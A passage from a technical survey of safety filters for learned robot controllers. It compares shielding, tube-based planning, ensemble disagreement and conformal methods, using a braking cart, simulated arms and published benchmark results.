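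They also found that in long rollouts the most suspicious fifth of the image patches contained over 80% of the total error. The average error over the whole image can therefore be low even when the prediction puts the object the robot is about to hit in the wrong place. *Towards Safe World Models* proposes counting an error as critical only if it changes a safety decision. For example, holding speed passes the cart's check by 10 cm. If the prediction is 5 cm too optimistic, the verdict is still correct, but an error of 25 cm causes the crash on the damp floor. According to the survey, few of the 163 works it draws on follow an error from the prediction to its consequences, so there is little evidence on how often a hallucination would make a real robot's filter accept an unsafe action.

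## Choosing among the candidates, and what to do when none passes

After the forward model predicts each candidate action's outcome and the classifier classifies it, the filter must choose a command to send to the motors. The rules for choosing differ in how much they interfere with the task and in whether they leave the robot with a safe action in the next cycle.

### Checking the safety value and switching

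One rule needs only the safety value V, which is negative wherever failure is unavoidable:

1. Take the action u that the nominal controller proposes.
2. Predict the next state under every disturbance in the set D, and find the lowest safety value among those states.
3. If that value is zero or more, apply u.
4. Otherwise, apply the action whose lowest value is highest.

If V is exact, this is the perfect filter. Hsu and colleagues define it through U_s(x), the set of actions that keep the next state in the maximal safe set whatever the disturbance does. They prove that a filter φ exists for which

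φ(x, u) = u whenever u is in U_s(x)

φ(x, u) is in U_s(x) whenever U_s(x) is not empty

A robot that starts in the maximal safe set and uses this filter never fails. By the same proposition, the best performance a task controller can reach behind the filter equals the best that any safe controller can reach.

A safe controller only uses actions in U_s(x), because after any other action the disturbance could force a failure. The filter passes those actions unchanged, so the best safe controller performs equally well with or without the filter. No filtered controller can do better, because any controller combined with the filter is itself safe.

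The cart's stopping test is a perfect filter because its formula gives the maximal safe set exactly. For a robot with more than about six state variables, nobody can compute that set on a grid. A trained network can approximate V, but then the proposition no longer applies. The filter lets unsafe actions through where the network overestimates V and blocks safe ones where it underestimates V.

Even a perfect filter can make a robot move badly. If the task controller keeps issuing commands that would take the robot out of the safe set, the filter overrides it intermittently, and Hsu and colleagues warn that the robot may then switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.

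### Simulating the fallback

Model predictive shielding does without a safety value. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, introduced it for robots whose dynamics are known exactly. In each cycle, the filter does the following:

1. Simulate the proposed action for one cycle.
2. From the state it leads to, simulate the fallback for up to N cycles.
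3. If the simulated robot reaches a state where the fallback can keep it for good, without failing on the way, apply the proposed action.
4. If it fails, or the N cycles run out first, apply the fallback.

If N is too small, the filter rejects safe actions. After holding its speed of 2 m/s for a cycle, the cart needs ten cycles of braking to stop. If N were 8, the simulation would end with the cart still moving, and the filter would reject holding speed even though the cart had room to stop.

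Computing time grows only in proportion to N. Bastani adds that if time runs out, the filter can safely stop checking and treat the state as one the fallback can't recover from. The robot then runs the fallback, which the filter already checked in an earlier cycle.

Bastani builds the fallback from two policies. One keeps the robot at a resting point, such as standing upright or hovering, and the other, the recovery policy, brings it there. Without a recovery policy, the filter would keep the robot from ever leaving a resting point. For a car, the recovery policy can be full braking. For a walking robot, Bastani suggests training one by reinforcement learning, starting from states that the task policy reaches.

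A badly trained recovery policy makes this filter more cautious but not less safe, because the filter simulates the policy before relying on it. This holds only if the simulation is accurate. Some resting points need active control. A pole balanced upright, for example, falls at the slightest push, so Bastani uses a feedback controller there and computes a region around the resting point within which the controller provably keeps the pole up.

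The task policy takes over again as soon as a task action passes the check, even if the recovery isn't finished, so a running robot may slow down for a few steps and then carry on running. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) extends it to dynamics learned from data.

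### Computing the smallest safe change

A switch throws the proposed action away even if a slightly weaker version would have been safe. The predictive safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, looks for a whole plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_task‖ over the plan u₀, …, u_(N−1)

subject to x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), where x₀ is the current state,

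every x_i outside F, every u_i within the motors' limits, and x_N in T

F is the failure set, and T is a set of states in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If a plan can start with u_task, the minimum is zero and the robot executes u_task unchanged. For the cart, the solution is the reduced acceleration of 0.93 m/s², followed by full braking.

Since the optimiser works out the plan afresh in every cycle, engineers need to supply a safe controller only for T. But the optimisation may have no solution, even if it had one in the cycle before, because a robot that could reach T in N steps may not be able to do so again from its new state. Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm allows for this:

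1. Look for a plan of N steps. If there is one, apply its first action.
2. If there is none, look for a plan one step shorter than the last one.
3. When no steps are left, the robot is in T, so apply the controller that keeps it there.

With an exact model, the second step always has a solution, namely the rest of the last plan.

They tested a version that allows for model error on a simulated pendulum. A learning algorithm had to swing it from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180 degrees, without going beyond 185 degrees or −60 degrees. T contained the states within 30 degrees of hanging down with a speed of at most 30 degrees per second. The filter planned 20 steps ahead, using a model fitted to data from the pendulum and updated after each episode. The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without crossing either limit. Without the filter,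 it crossed them. The filter intervened less as the model improved. A pendulum has only two state variables, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the optimisation would work with an arm and a table of cups.

### Why a filter can't cross off continuous actions

If a robot has only a few possible actions, a filter can check each one and reject the unsafe ones, as the cart's filter does with braking, holding speed and accelerating. But most motors accept any value within a range, so the possible actions are infinite. Even if an engineer allowed only ten levels per motor, an arm with seven motors would have ten million combinations to check in every cycle.

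An early answer came from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. Their "safety layer" predicts a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, that has to stay below a limit C. It assumes that over one step the action a changes this quantity linearly:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here s is the current state and s′ the next one. A small neural network learns g(s), which describes how strongly each component of the action affects c. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a formula gives the smallest correction:

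a* = a − λ g(s), with λ = max{ 0, (c(s) + g(s) · a − C) / (g(s) · g(s)) }

Suppose a ball at position 0.85 must stay below 0.90, and each unit of commanded velocity moves it by 0.1 per step. A command of 1 would take it to 0.95, which is 0.05 too far. Then λ is 0.05/0.1² = 5, and the corrected command is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to the limit. This calculation takes only a few operations and avoids testing possible velocities one by one. The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time. That assumption might fail in a corner between two walls, although Dalal and colleagues saw no problem at corners in their tests.

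They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball had to follow a target or a spaceship had to reach one without touching the walls. For each task, they learned g from 1,000 episodes of random actions. In the training that followed, none of the ten runs per task broke a limit. When they replaced the layer with a reward penalty near the walls, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation.

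These results depend on the layer needing to look only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues set the limits slightly inside the walls to leave room for inertia. This gap was 0.05 in the spaceship tasks, where the corridor was 1 wide. The cart would need a gap of 1 m at 2 m/s. The linear formula also predicts no change when the action is zero. This is right for the ball, whose action is its velocity, but wrong for a spaceship coasting towards a wall with its engines off.

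When Dalal and colleagues collected the training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network g predicted more accurately, but the safety layer performed worse. They attribute this to less exploration in the data.

### Sampling several candidates and keeping the safest

A vision-language-action policy outputs many actions at once, and the only available forward model may be a contact simulator or a video network, neither of which is easy to optimise through. A filter can instead sample several candidate chunks of actions from the policy and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations. Bolla's filter does this, but it considers other chunks only if the simulator predicts a violation from the first, and it tries its two lifting motions only if the simulator predicts a violation from all sixteen.

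When its forward model was an exact copy of the simulated world, this filter raised the share of safe episodes for every combination of policy and benchmark that Bolla tested. The gains ranged from 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on LIBERO and its perturbed variant, LIBERO-Plus. With the policy π0.5, the filter used something other than the first chunk in fewer than 5% of decisions on these two benchmarks. On three tasks from RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, the gain was 30.8 points, mostly from a single task with a coffee mug.

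A perfect forward model did not always prevent violations. In one combination, the share of safe episodes rose from 40.4% to only 63.4%.

### Recognising danger and ranking actions

A simple alarm only has to detect that the robot is in a dangerous situation, but a filter that samples actions also needs its forward model or critic to identify which action is safe in that situation. Bolla measured the two abilities separately.

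Both measurements use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To measure recognition, Bolla pooled the candidates from all decisions, so most pairs compared candidates from different situations. To measure ranking, he compared candidates only within each decision that had both safe and unsafe ones, then averaged the results.

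A critic can have a high pooled AUROC even if its scores don't depend on the actions. Suppose there are two decisions with 16 candidates each. In one, the hand is next to a cup and 12 candidates are unsafe. In the other, the hand is in open space and 1 candidate is unsafe. A critic that scores every candidate near the cup 0.9 and every candidate in open space 0.1 has a pooled AUROC of about 0.86. Within each decision, its AUROC is 0.5 because all 16 candidates get the same score.

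Bolla trained six safety critics on 46,202 decisions, with the simulator labelling all sixteen candidates at each. Five critics received the candidate action along with object positions, images or the policy's internal features. Their pooled AUROC ranged from 0.778 to 0.864. The sixth received only the state and also scored 0.864. Within single decisions, the five that received the action scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing. Training one of them to rank candidates made no difference.

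Learned models that predict the future did no better. A dynamics network scored 0.571 within decisions, and a world model built on DINOv2 features scored about 0.45. Cosmos Policy, which predicts video, had a median error of 6.5 mm when predicting where disturbed objects would end up, compared with 5.8 mm for predicting that nothing would move.

The training data may explain much of these results. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) had both safe and unsafe candidates, and the critics could learn to rank candidates only from those. All the data came from one policy. Even so, when the first chunk was unsafe and a safe one existed, the best critic picked a safe one 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice, though that comparison rests on only 104 decisions.

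### How exact the starting state must be

Bolla also gave the exact simulator slightly wrong positions for the objects that the robot was not touching. When the median position error was 3.18 mm, the filter lost 70% of its safety gain on the LIBERO-Spatial suite. It lost 34% on LIBERO-10, but there the uncertainty intervals overlapped those for exact positions.

Part of this loss came from the 5 mm limit on moving other objects. A position error can make an object appear to have moved that far already, and the filter then can't flag a new violation. When Bolla removed this effect, the loss fell to 39% and 21%. The remaining loss came from predicting the motion from a slightly wrong starting point.

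Error degraded the simulator's ranking of candidate actions well before it degraded the detection of unsafe ones. At a median error of 2.35 mm on recorded LIBERO-Spatial decisions, the simulator still detected unsafe first chunks with an AUROC of 0.95, but the rate at which it then chose a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%. Choosing at random would have achieved 28%. The candidates at one decision come from the same policy and can differ by only a few millimetres, so a small error can reorder them.

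The median position error was a poor guide to how much of the safety gain was lost. A network that estimated positions from images had a median error of 0.56 mm for objects outside the task, but a tenth of its errors exceeded 3.4 mm. Its estimates preserved 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain than artificial noise with nearly the same median error. Accuracy requirements for a robot's perception therefore need to limit large errors as well as the median.

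The accuracy of the simulator's physical constants also mattered. On LIBERO-10, the filter chose a safe alternative 64% to 69% of the time when the simulator's friction was wrong by 10%, compared with 82% when positions were off by a median of 9.42 mm.

Bolla is a single independent researcher whose results all come from simulation. Some of the ranking measurements are based on fewer than twenty decisions, and the full check is too slow for a moving robot. Most importantly, ranking contributed little to the gain. Bolla ran a version that tried the two lifting motions whenever the first chunk looked unsafe and never considered the policy's other candidates. Its safety rate was within 0.8 points of the full filter's on LIBERO-Spatial and within 3.5 points on LIBERO-10, although it reduced task success slightly more on LIBERO-10. Ranking without the lifts fell short of the full filter's safety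 rate by 5.8 points on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 points on LIBERO-10.

So a filter with a good fallback may not need to rank sixteen similar candidates. It still has to determine whether the fallback is safer than the first chunk. In this test the exact simulator made that comparison, so the results don't show whether a trained critic could.

### A learned ranking behind a geometric shield

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) instead separates ranking candidates from approving them. A world model predicts the consequences of up to sixteen candidates over two seconds. Trained networks then estimate how likely each candidate is to make progress, collide, get stuck or fail. These estimates only determine the ranking. A shield with no learned parts approves or rejects candidates using eight geometric and physical checks, including whether the volume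 the robot sweeps through is free and whether the robot could still stop in time afterwards. The robot executes the best-ranked candidate that passes all eight.

An error in the ranking therefore can't make the robot execute an action that the shield rejects. Zhong and colleagues contrast this with heavily penalizing predicted collisions in the score, where an unsafe action could still rank first if the prediction were wrong enough.

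They ran 600 simulated episodes of long manipulation tasks with each version:

| Version | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| One-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Learned ranking, no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Learned ranking and full shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
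| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions, and the full version prevented many more than the one-step check. Adding the ranking to the shield raised success by 7 points. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference that large only about 1.4% of the time. Adding the shield to the ranking cut collisions from 9% to 3%, which is unlikely to be chance, but raised success by only 3 points, which could easily be chance.

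Collisions still occurred in 3% of episodes when both parts were running. The shield enforces only what its checks cover, and Zhong and colleagues list hazards that the checks miss, such as a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor doesn't detect or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

Their collision detector shows the same pattern as Bolla's critics, with a pooled AUROC of 0.88 against 0.84 for a version that ignored the action. They did not run their planned offline test of whether the ranking picks better candidates, but the ranking clearly helped the robot in the closed loop, halving collisions without any shield. This may be because their candidates came from a learned policy, an optimiser and a library of standard movements, and so differed more from each other than sixteen samples from one policy. The low success rate of random choice suggests that they did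 differ a lot.

Some of the paper's other figures are hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues report that, with each threshold set to catch 90% of collisions on validation data, the detector missed 14% of collisions and a random detector missed 88%. A random detector with such a threshold should miss only about 10% on new data, so their description of the procedure must be incomplete. They also ran no tests on a physical robot.

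### Deciding within the cycle

On the robot's own computer, Zhong and colleagues' full decision took a median of 590 ms, while the shield took 14 ms. At 2 m/s, the cart travels 1.18 m in 590 ms and about 3 cm in 14 ms. If it started 1.3 m from the wall and held that speed during the full decision, it would be 12 cm from the wall when the decision finished.

Zhong and colleagues therefore run the two parts separately. The shield checks every action inside the control loop, and the controller uses the latest ranking it has received. If that ranking is too old, the controller relies on only the policy and the shield. Moving the world model to a nearby server cut the median decision time to 165 ms, but 0.4% of decisions then took longer than the 300 ms allowed. A late ranking can make the robot worse at its task, but it doesn't interrupt the shield's checks.

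The same division would not help Bolla's filter, because its safety check is the slow simulation. If the simulation doesn't finish in time, the robot has to act on an unchecked chunk or run a fallback that nobody has checked for the current state.

### When no candidate passes

Drawing more samples often doesn't produce a safe action. When π0.5's first chunk was unsafe, Bolla found no safe chunk among 64 candidates in 43% of cases on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10. When all of the first 16 candidates were unsafe, going to 64 produced a safe one only a quarter of the time.

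The extra samples would have helped far more if the candidates were independent. If each had a 5% chance of being safe, all 16 would be unsafe 44% of the time, but all 64 only about 4%. The candidates fail together because they all come from the same policy in the same situation. If the policy has learned to reach for a bowl past a cup, every sample may brush the cup.

There was often a safe action that the policy did not propose. At 106 decisions where all sixteen candidates were unsafe, drawing new samples helped in 6% of cases, holding the arm still in 66%, and moving the arm first in 76%. Small systematic changes to the first chunk also produced a safe action far more often than drawing new samples did. But when Bolla used these changes instead of the lifting motions during whole episodes, the safety rate did not improve.

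When no candidate passes, the outcome depends on the filter's checks in earlier cycles. In model predictive shielding, those checks ensured that the fallback still works, so the robot can use it. Hsu and colleagues' general theorem has three conditions that the designer must meet. First, the fallback must keep the robot out of the failure set permanently, from every state the filter allows the robot to enter and under every disturbance in D. Second, whenever the fallback's own action would pass the check, the filter must output an action that passes. Third, the robot must start in a state from which the fallback works.

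Bolla's lifting motions don't meet the first requirement. The filter looks half a second ahead and doesn't require a chunk to end in a state where the robot can stay. So a chunk can pass even if it leaves the hand moving towards a cup too fast to stop, and at the next decision both lifts may fail the check too. The filter then executes the option with the fewest predicted violations, which may still break something.

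Zhong and colleagues' shield accepts an action only after checking that the robot could stop afterward. When no candidate passes, the robot first brakes. If that doesn't resolve the situation, it backs up to the last state where some candidate was acceptable, then tries a larger and more varied set of candidates, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control. Zhong and colleagues recommend reporting the collision rate together with how often each step occurs.

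Braking is the right fallback only where standing still is safe. A drone has to hover, and an arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate has to lift it away before the wax overheats. A remote operator may take many seconds to respond, so the robot must reach a state where it can wait safely before it calls for help.

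## Allowing for a model that is wrong

The fallback protects the robot only if the forward model correctly predicted that it would work. On the damp floor, the cart crashed because its filter overestimated the braking. Engineers can leave room for such errors in advance, or have the filter check for signs of them while the robot runs.

### Checking every state the robot could reach

Suppose an engineer knows only that the cart's braking lies between 1.6 and 2 m/s². Instead of one predicted state per cycle, the filter can compute the forward-reachable set R(k), which contains every state the robot could be in after k cycles:

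R(0) = { x }

R(k+1) = { f(x, u(k), d) : x in R(k), d in D }

Here u(k) is the planned action, and the disturbance set D contains every braking strength in the range. Engineers call the sequence of sets a tube. When the cart brakes from 2 m/s, its tube is:

| Cycles of braking | Distance covered | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190–0.192 m | 1.80–1.84 m/s |
| 5 | 0.75–0.80 m | 1.0–1.2 m/s |
| 10 | 1.00–1.20 m | 0–0.4 m/s |
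| 13 | 1.00–1.25 m | 0 m/s |

A plan passes if no set in the tube contains a failure state and the last set lies entirely inside T, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe indefinitely. At 1.3 m from the wall, braking immediately passes, but holding speed for one cycle before braking does not.

For the cart, simulating only the weakest braking would be enough, because that is always the worst case. An arm carrying a jug of unknown weight has no single worst case, because a heavy jug makes the arm slow to stop, a light one can make it set off too fast, and which is more dangerous depends on where the obstacles are. For the arm, the filter therefore needs the whole set, or a larger set that contains it and is easier to compute.

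Allowing for model error restricts how the cart can move. If the filter assumes braking of 2 m/s², it lets the cart travel at up to 2.28 m/s when the wall is 1.3 m away. If it allows for braking of only 1.6 m/s², the limit is 2.04 m/s. If it also allows for an oil spill that cuts braking to 1 m/s², the limit is 1.61 m/s, even on a dry floor.

In a tight space, a wide tube can rule out every plan. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide has to drive down a passage 80 cm wide, and its wheels can slip up to 1 cm sideways in each cycle. After ten cycles the tube reaches both walls, so the filter stops the robot from going further.

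Much of that width is unnecessary, because a real robot would measure its drift and steer against it. Tube-based planning includes these corrections in the prediction. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, write the action that the robot carries out as

u = v + K(x − z)

where v is the planned action, z is the planned state, x is the actual state and K determines how strongly the robot corrects the difference. If the robot removes half of its sideways offset in each cycle, the offset can't exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 cm, which leaves 8 cm on each side. The corrections use some of the steering range, so the plan has to manage with the rest.

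### One tube for each of several networks

A tube is only as good as the set D, and nobody knows in advance how wrong a learned model can be. Gronauer and colleagues' method, X-MPSC, estimates this with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Their predictions should be similar where recordings are plentiful, but they tend to differ where recordings are scarce.

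Gronauer and colleagues train five networks, each of which predicts the next state and how far off that prediction might be. The filter computes one tube per network and looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed action. All five tubes must avoid the failure set and end in T. If no plan meets these conditions, the robot continues with the previous one, as in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter.

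The tests used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, reaching with a two-joint arm and flying a drone. The networks started with 8,000 samples from a safe but clumsy controller. Recording that many on a real robot would take less than three minutes. While a policy learned each task, the filter generally allowed far fewer violations than five other reinforcement-learning methods. One of the five, the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, came close only on the drone task. The policy scored somewhat lower on the tasks than the best rival method.

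Adding rough equations of motion to the networks cut violations by about a factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone, even though the equations' physical parameters were wrong by 20%. With the equations included, the networks had to learn only the equations' errors.

The guarantee holds only if the robot's real path stays inside the ensemble's tubes, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption. Each network models its error as a bell curve, which has no outer limit. In the equations as written, the new error added at each step extends one standard deviation from the mean. In two dimensions, that region is an ellipse containing only about 39% of outcomes.

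A larger ensemble reduced violations in the pendulum tests but can make the filter more cautious, because one bad network is enough to rule out a safe plan. In most tasks the solver failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but with the two-joint arm it failed in about 39% of steps in the worst case. After too many failures in a row, the program replaced the hard safety limits with penalties, so the guarantee no longer held. Because the computation was slow, the team used at most 20 neurons in each hidden layer, far too few for a model that works from camera images.

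### Treating unfamiliar steps as failures

UNISafe applies ensemble disagreement to world models. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, kept the world model as it was and trained a separate ensemble of small networks to predict its next latent. They measure disagreement as

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

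where H measures how spread out a prediction is. Suppose five networks all predict that a block will slide between 1 and 3 cm. Their average is as spread out as each prediction, so u is zero. The uncertainty comes from the block's behaviour, and more recordings would not remove it. If each network instead predicts a different exact distance, u is large, because the networks have not learned what the block will do.

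The filter then counts a step with too much disagreement as a failure, by changing the margin to

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where l(z) is the usual failure classifier's score, ε is the highest disagreement allowed and κ is a positive constant. The team retrained the safety value with this margin. The filter therefore also avoids states from which the robot would later be forced into an unfamiliar step.

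The disagreement has to be about the step from one latent to the next, because the predicted latent alone can look normal. In one example, a simulated car drove into a region missing from the recordings, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. Only the jump was unfamiliar, since the predicted scene resembled those in the recordings.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on familiar recordings because they had no examples of unfamiliar steps. This limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. In a test where the car's 1,000 training drives never entered the failure set, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. When the team raised ε by 0.3, the filter recognised only 43%.

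They also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each version ran from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
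| UNISafe with a simpler measure of disagreement | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

The simpler measure, the variance of the networks' average predictions, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

On a physical arm playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the earlier filter. UNISafe also makes the robot halt and ask for help if even the fallback's action leads to too much disagreement. Changing one block's colour left the disagreement low enough for the robot to continue, but larger changes to the scene made it halt.

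### Networks that agree and are wrong

Suppose an engineer trains an ensemble of five networks on recordings of the cart on dry floors. On the damp floor, all five receive a familiar distance and speed and predict braking of 2 m/s², so their disagreement is close to zero even though the cart is about to crash. An ensemble can detect an input that is unlike the recordings, but here the damp floor changes how the cart brakes without changing the input.

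Disagreement can also fade during a rollout that starts from an unfamiliar state. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied this in the type of recurrent world model that UNISafe uses. They trained models on four simulated tasks, such as running and hopping, and predicted 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. To measure the true error, they ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted positions of the robot's body parts with the simulated ones.

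When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement between the networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the true error kept growing. Each prediction tended to move the latent towards regions that were common in the training data, which Berger and colleagues call attractors. Once the latent was there, the networks agreed about the next step, even though the real robot was in a different state. The evidence for this pull is a set of two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings. The evidence for the gap between disagreement and error is firmer, with 500 rollouts per setting.

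The rollouts also overestimated the task reward, probably because a trained robot does well in the familiar regions. A safety value learned from such rollouts could be too optimistic for the same reason, although the team did not test safety values.

UNISafe is partly protected against this effect. The safety recursion keeps the worst margin along a rollout, so one flagged step gives the whole rollout a bad score, even if later steps look familiar. UNISafe can still miss a rollout that goes wrong gradually, with every step below the threshold.

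When the world model in these tests received a new observation at every step, its predictions from unfamiliar states became more accurate instead of less. A running robot already receives such observations and can use them to measure how wrong the last prediction was.

### Adjusting the threshold from the safety value

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents one such method, ACoFi, which adjusts the filter's threshold after every cycle. The filter records the critic's score for the action it takes. When the next image arrives, it computes what the score should have been, using the recursion that trained the critic. If the recorded score was higher, the critic overestimated the action's safety, and the filter adds the difference to a list of past errors. It then adds an allowance, taken from this list, to the score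 that the next action needs.

The allowance is large enough to cover a share 1 − α(t) of the past errors, and the filter updates α(t) after every cycle:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error was larger than the allowance and 0 otherwise. With a target α of 0.2 and a step size λ of 0.05, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.04, which tends to increase the allowance. Each cycle without a miss raises α(t) by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one cycle in five is a miss.

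This procedure, adaptive conformal inference, does not assume that new data resemble old data. Its guarantee covers only the long-run average rate of misses. If α(t) starts at 0.2, the share of misses after T cycles differs from 20% by at most 17/T. The bound therefore allows a miss in each of the first 21 cycles.

Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car with random variation in speed and steering that was absent from training. When both varied, the car spent an average of 17.8 steps per run below the required safety value without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the figures were 287 without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on α. The car reached about one goal per run with either filter and six without one.

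These violation counts are based on the learned safety value, not on collisions. If the value rates an unsafe state as safe, the count misses that violation too.

### Judging an action by the worst nearby state

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly. In each cycle, their filter does the following:

1. Encode the new image into a latent and measure its distance from the latent that the model predicted one cycle earlier.
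2. Add this distance to the list of recent errors.
3. Choose a radius from the list by adaptive conformal inference, up to a fixed maximum.
4. Predict the latent that the proposed action leads to.
5. Search all latents within the radius of that prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
6. Let the action through if that value is above the threshold, and otherwise apply the fallback.

The maximum radius comes from recordings made before deployment. It keeps the search close to the prediction, although some latents within the radius may not correspond to any physical scene. A larger maximum covers bigger prediction errors but can make the filter too cautious. The filter uses the maximum until it has measured enough of these errors, so the robot starts cautiously.

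The coverage theorem limits how often the true error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is at least a 95% chance that this happens in no more than 30% of cycles, plus the same 17/T. For the physical arm, the chance is 75% and the limit is 45% of cycles. The theorem doesn't restrict which cycles these are, so they could include the one in which the robot knocks something over. It also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration recordings. A change in the physics breaks that assumption, and the filter's own recovery movements can break it too if the recordings contain none.

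Covering the error of one step also doesn't make the robot safe, because the safety value is still calculated as if the model were right about every later step. When the cart brakes from 2 m/s on the damp floor, the error after one cycle is about 0.04, counting a metre and a metre per second equally. The worst state within that radius of the predicted state has a safety value about 6 cm lower. This makes the filter more cautious, but not enough to cover the extra 25 cm the cart needs to stop compared with a dry floor.

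A filter with explicit equations could use the same observation better, because the error in a latent doesn't identify which physical quantity is wrong. One cycle of braking lowers the cart's speed by 0.16 m/s instead of 0.20, so its braking must be 1.6 m/s². If the difference between two speed readings can be wrong by 0.02 m/s, the braking lies between 1.4 and 1.8 m/s², and the filter can recompute the whole tube with that range.

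### A slippery patch, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with ACoFi, UNISafe and Nakamura and colleagues' filter. In the first test, a simulated car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the patch than outside it and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps because the critic and the value used to check it came from the same wrong world model. The prediction error in Cao and Bansal's filter rose sharply when the car entered the patch, and the filter steered the car away in time. This single illustrated case was chosen to show a weakness in the other methods, so it does not give a failure rate.

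In the second test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model made only its ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. The researchers then changed the time step that the world model used or fed it images up to four steps old. Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. UNISafe often classified the scene as unfamiliar, and the arm stalled before finishing the task.

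In the third test, a physical arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 20 successful and 20 failing movements under each of three conditions with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in total. In normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, ACoFi and the filter from Nakamura and colleagues prevented few failures. UNISafe prevented many because it flagged the jerk as an unfamiliar action, and the new filter also prevented many.

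In the last condition, the world model received images ten steps old, a delay of two thirds of a second. The new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. The old images looked familiar, so UNISafe's measure of disagreement stayed low, but they no longer matched what the model predicted from the arm's movements. A large prediction error can therefore indicate either a camera problem or a wrong model, although the filter can't distinguish the two.

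Each rescue count comes from only 20 replays, and unlike a real policy, a replayed movement doesn't adapt after the filter intervenes. The new filter took about 40 ms of the arm's 67 ms cycle, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the others.

### The first error

The methods protect against different errors:

| Basis for caution | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds and tubes | Any error within the bounds, including the first | Errors outside the bounds |
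| Disagreement in an ensemble | Steps unlike the recordings, before the robot takes them | Changed physics in a familiar-looking scene |
| Drops in the learned safety value | A critic that new images show to be too optimistic | Errors that the critic and its check share |
| Observed prediction error | A mismatch that has already appeared and continues | The first mismatch, if it comes too late to recover |

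Suppose oil covers the last metre of floor before the wall and cuts the cart's braking to 1 m/s². The ordinary filter lets the cart reach the oil at 2 m/s. The first prediction error appears when the cart brakes on the oil. By then the cart needs 2 m to stop and has 1 m or less, so it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s or more, whatever the filter does next.

A filter that adjusts to observed errors can leave its smallest safety margin just before this happens. While the cart holds its speed on the dry floor, every prediction is right, so the radius shrinks. The simulated car got through the slippery patch safely because the first error appeared while it still had room to steer.

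An ensemble could help if the camera shows the oil, the latent representation includes it and the training data contain nothing similar. If the oil is invisible, only a limit set in advance can prevent the crash. A filter designed for braking of only 1 m/s² lets the cart reach the oil at no more than 1.41 m/s, which is just slow enough for it to stop in time. This requires the engineer to anticipate oil and the cart to drive slowly near every wall.

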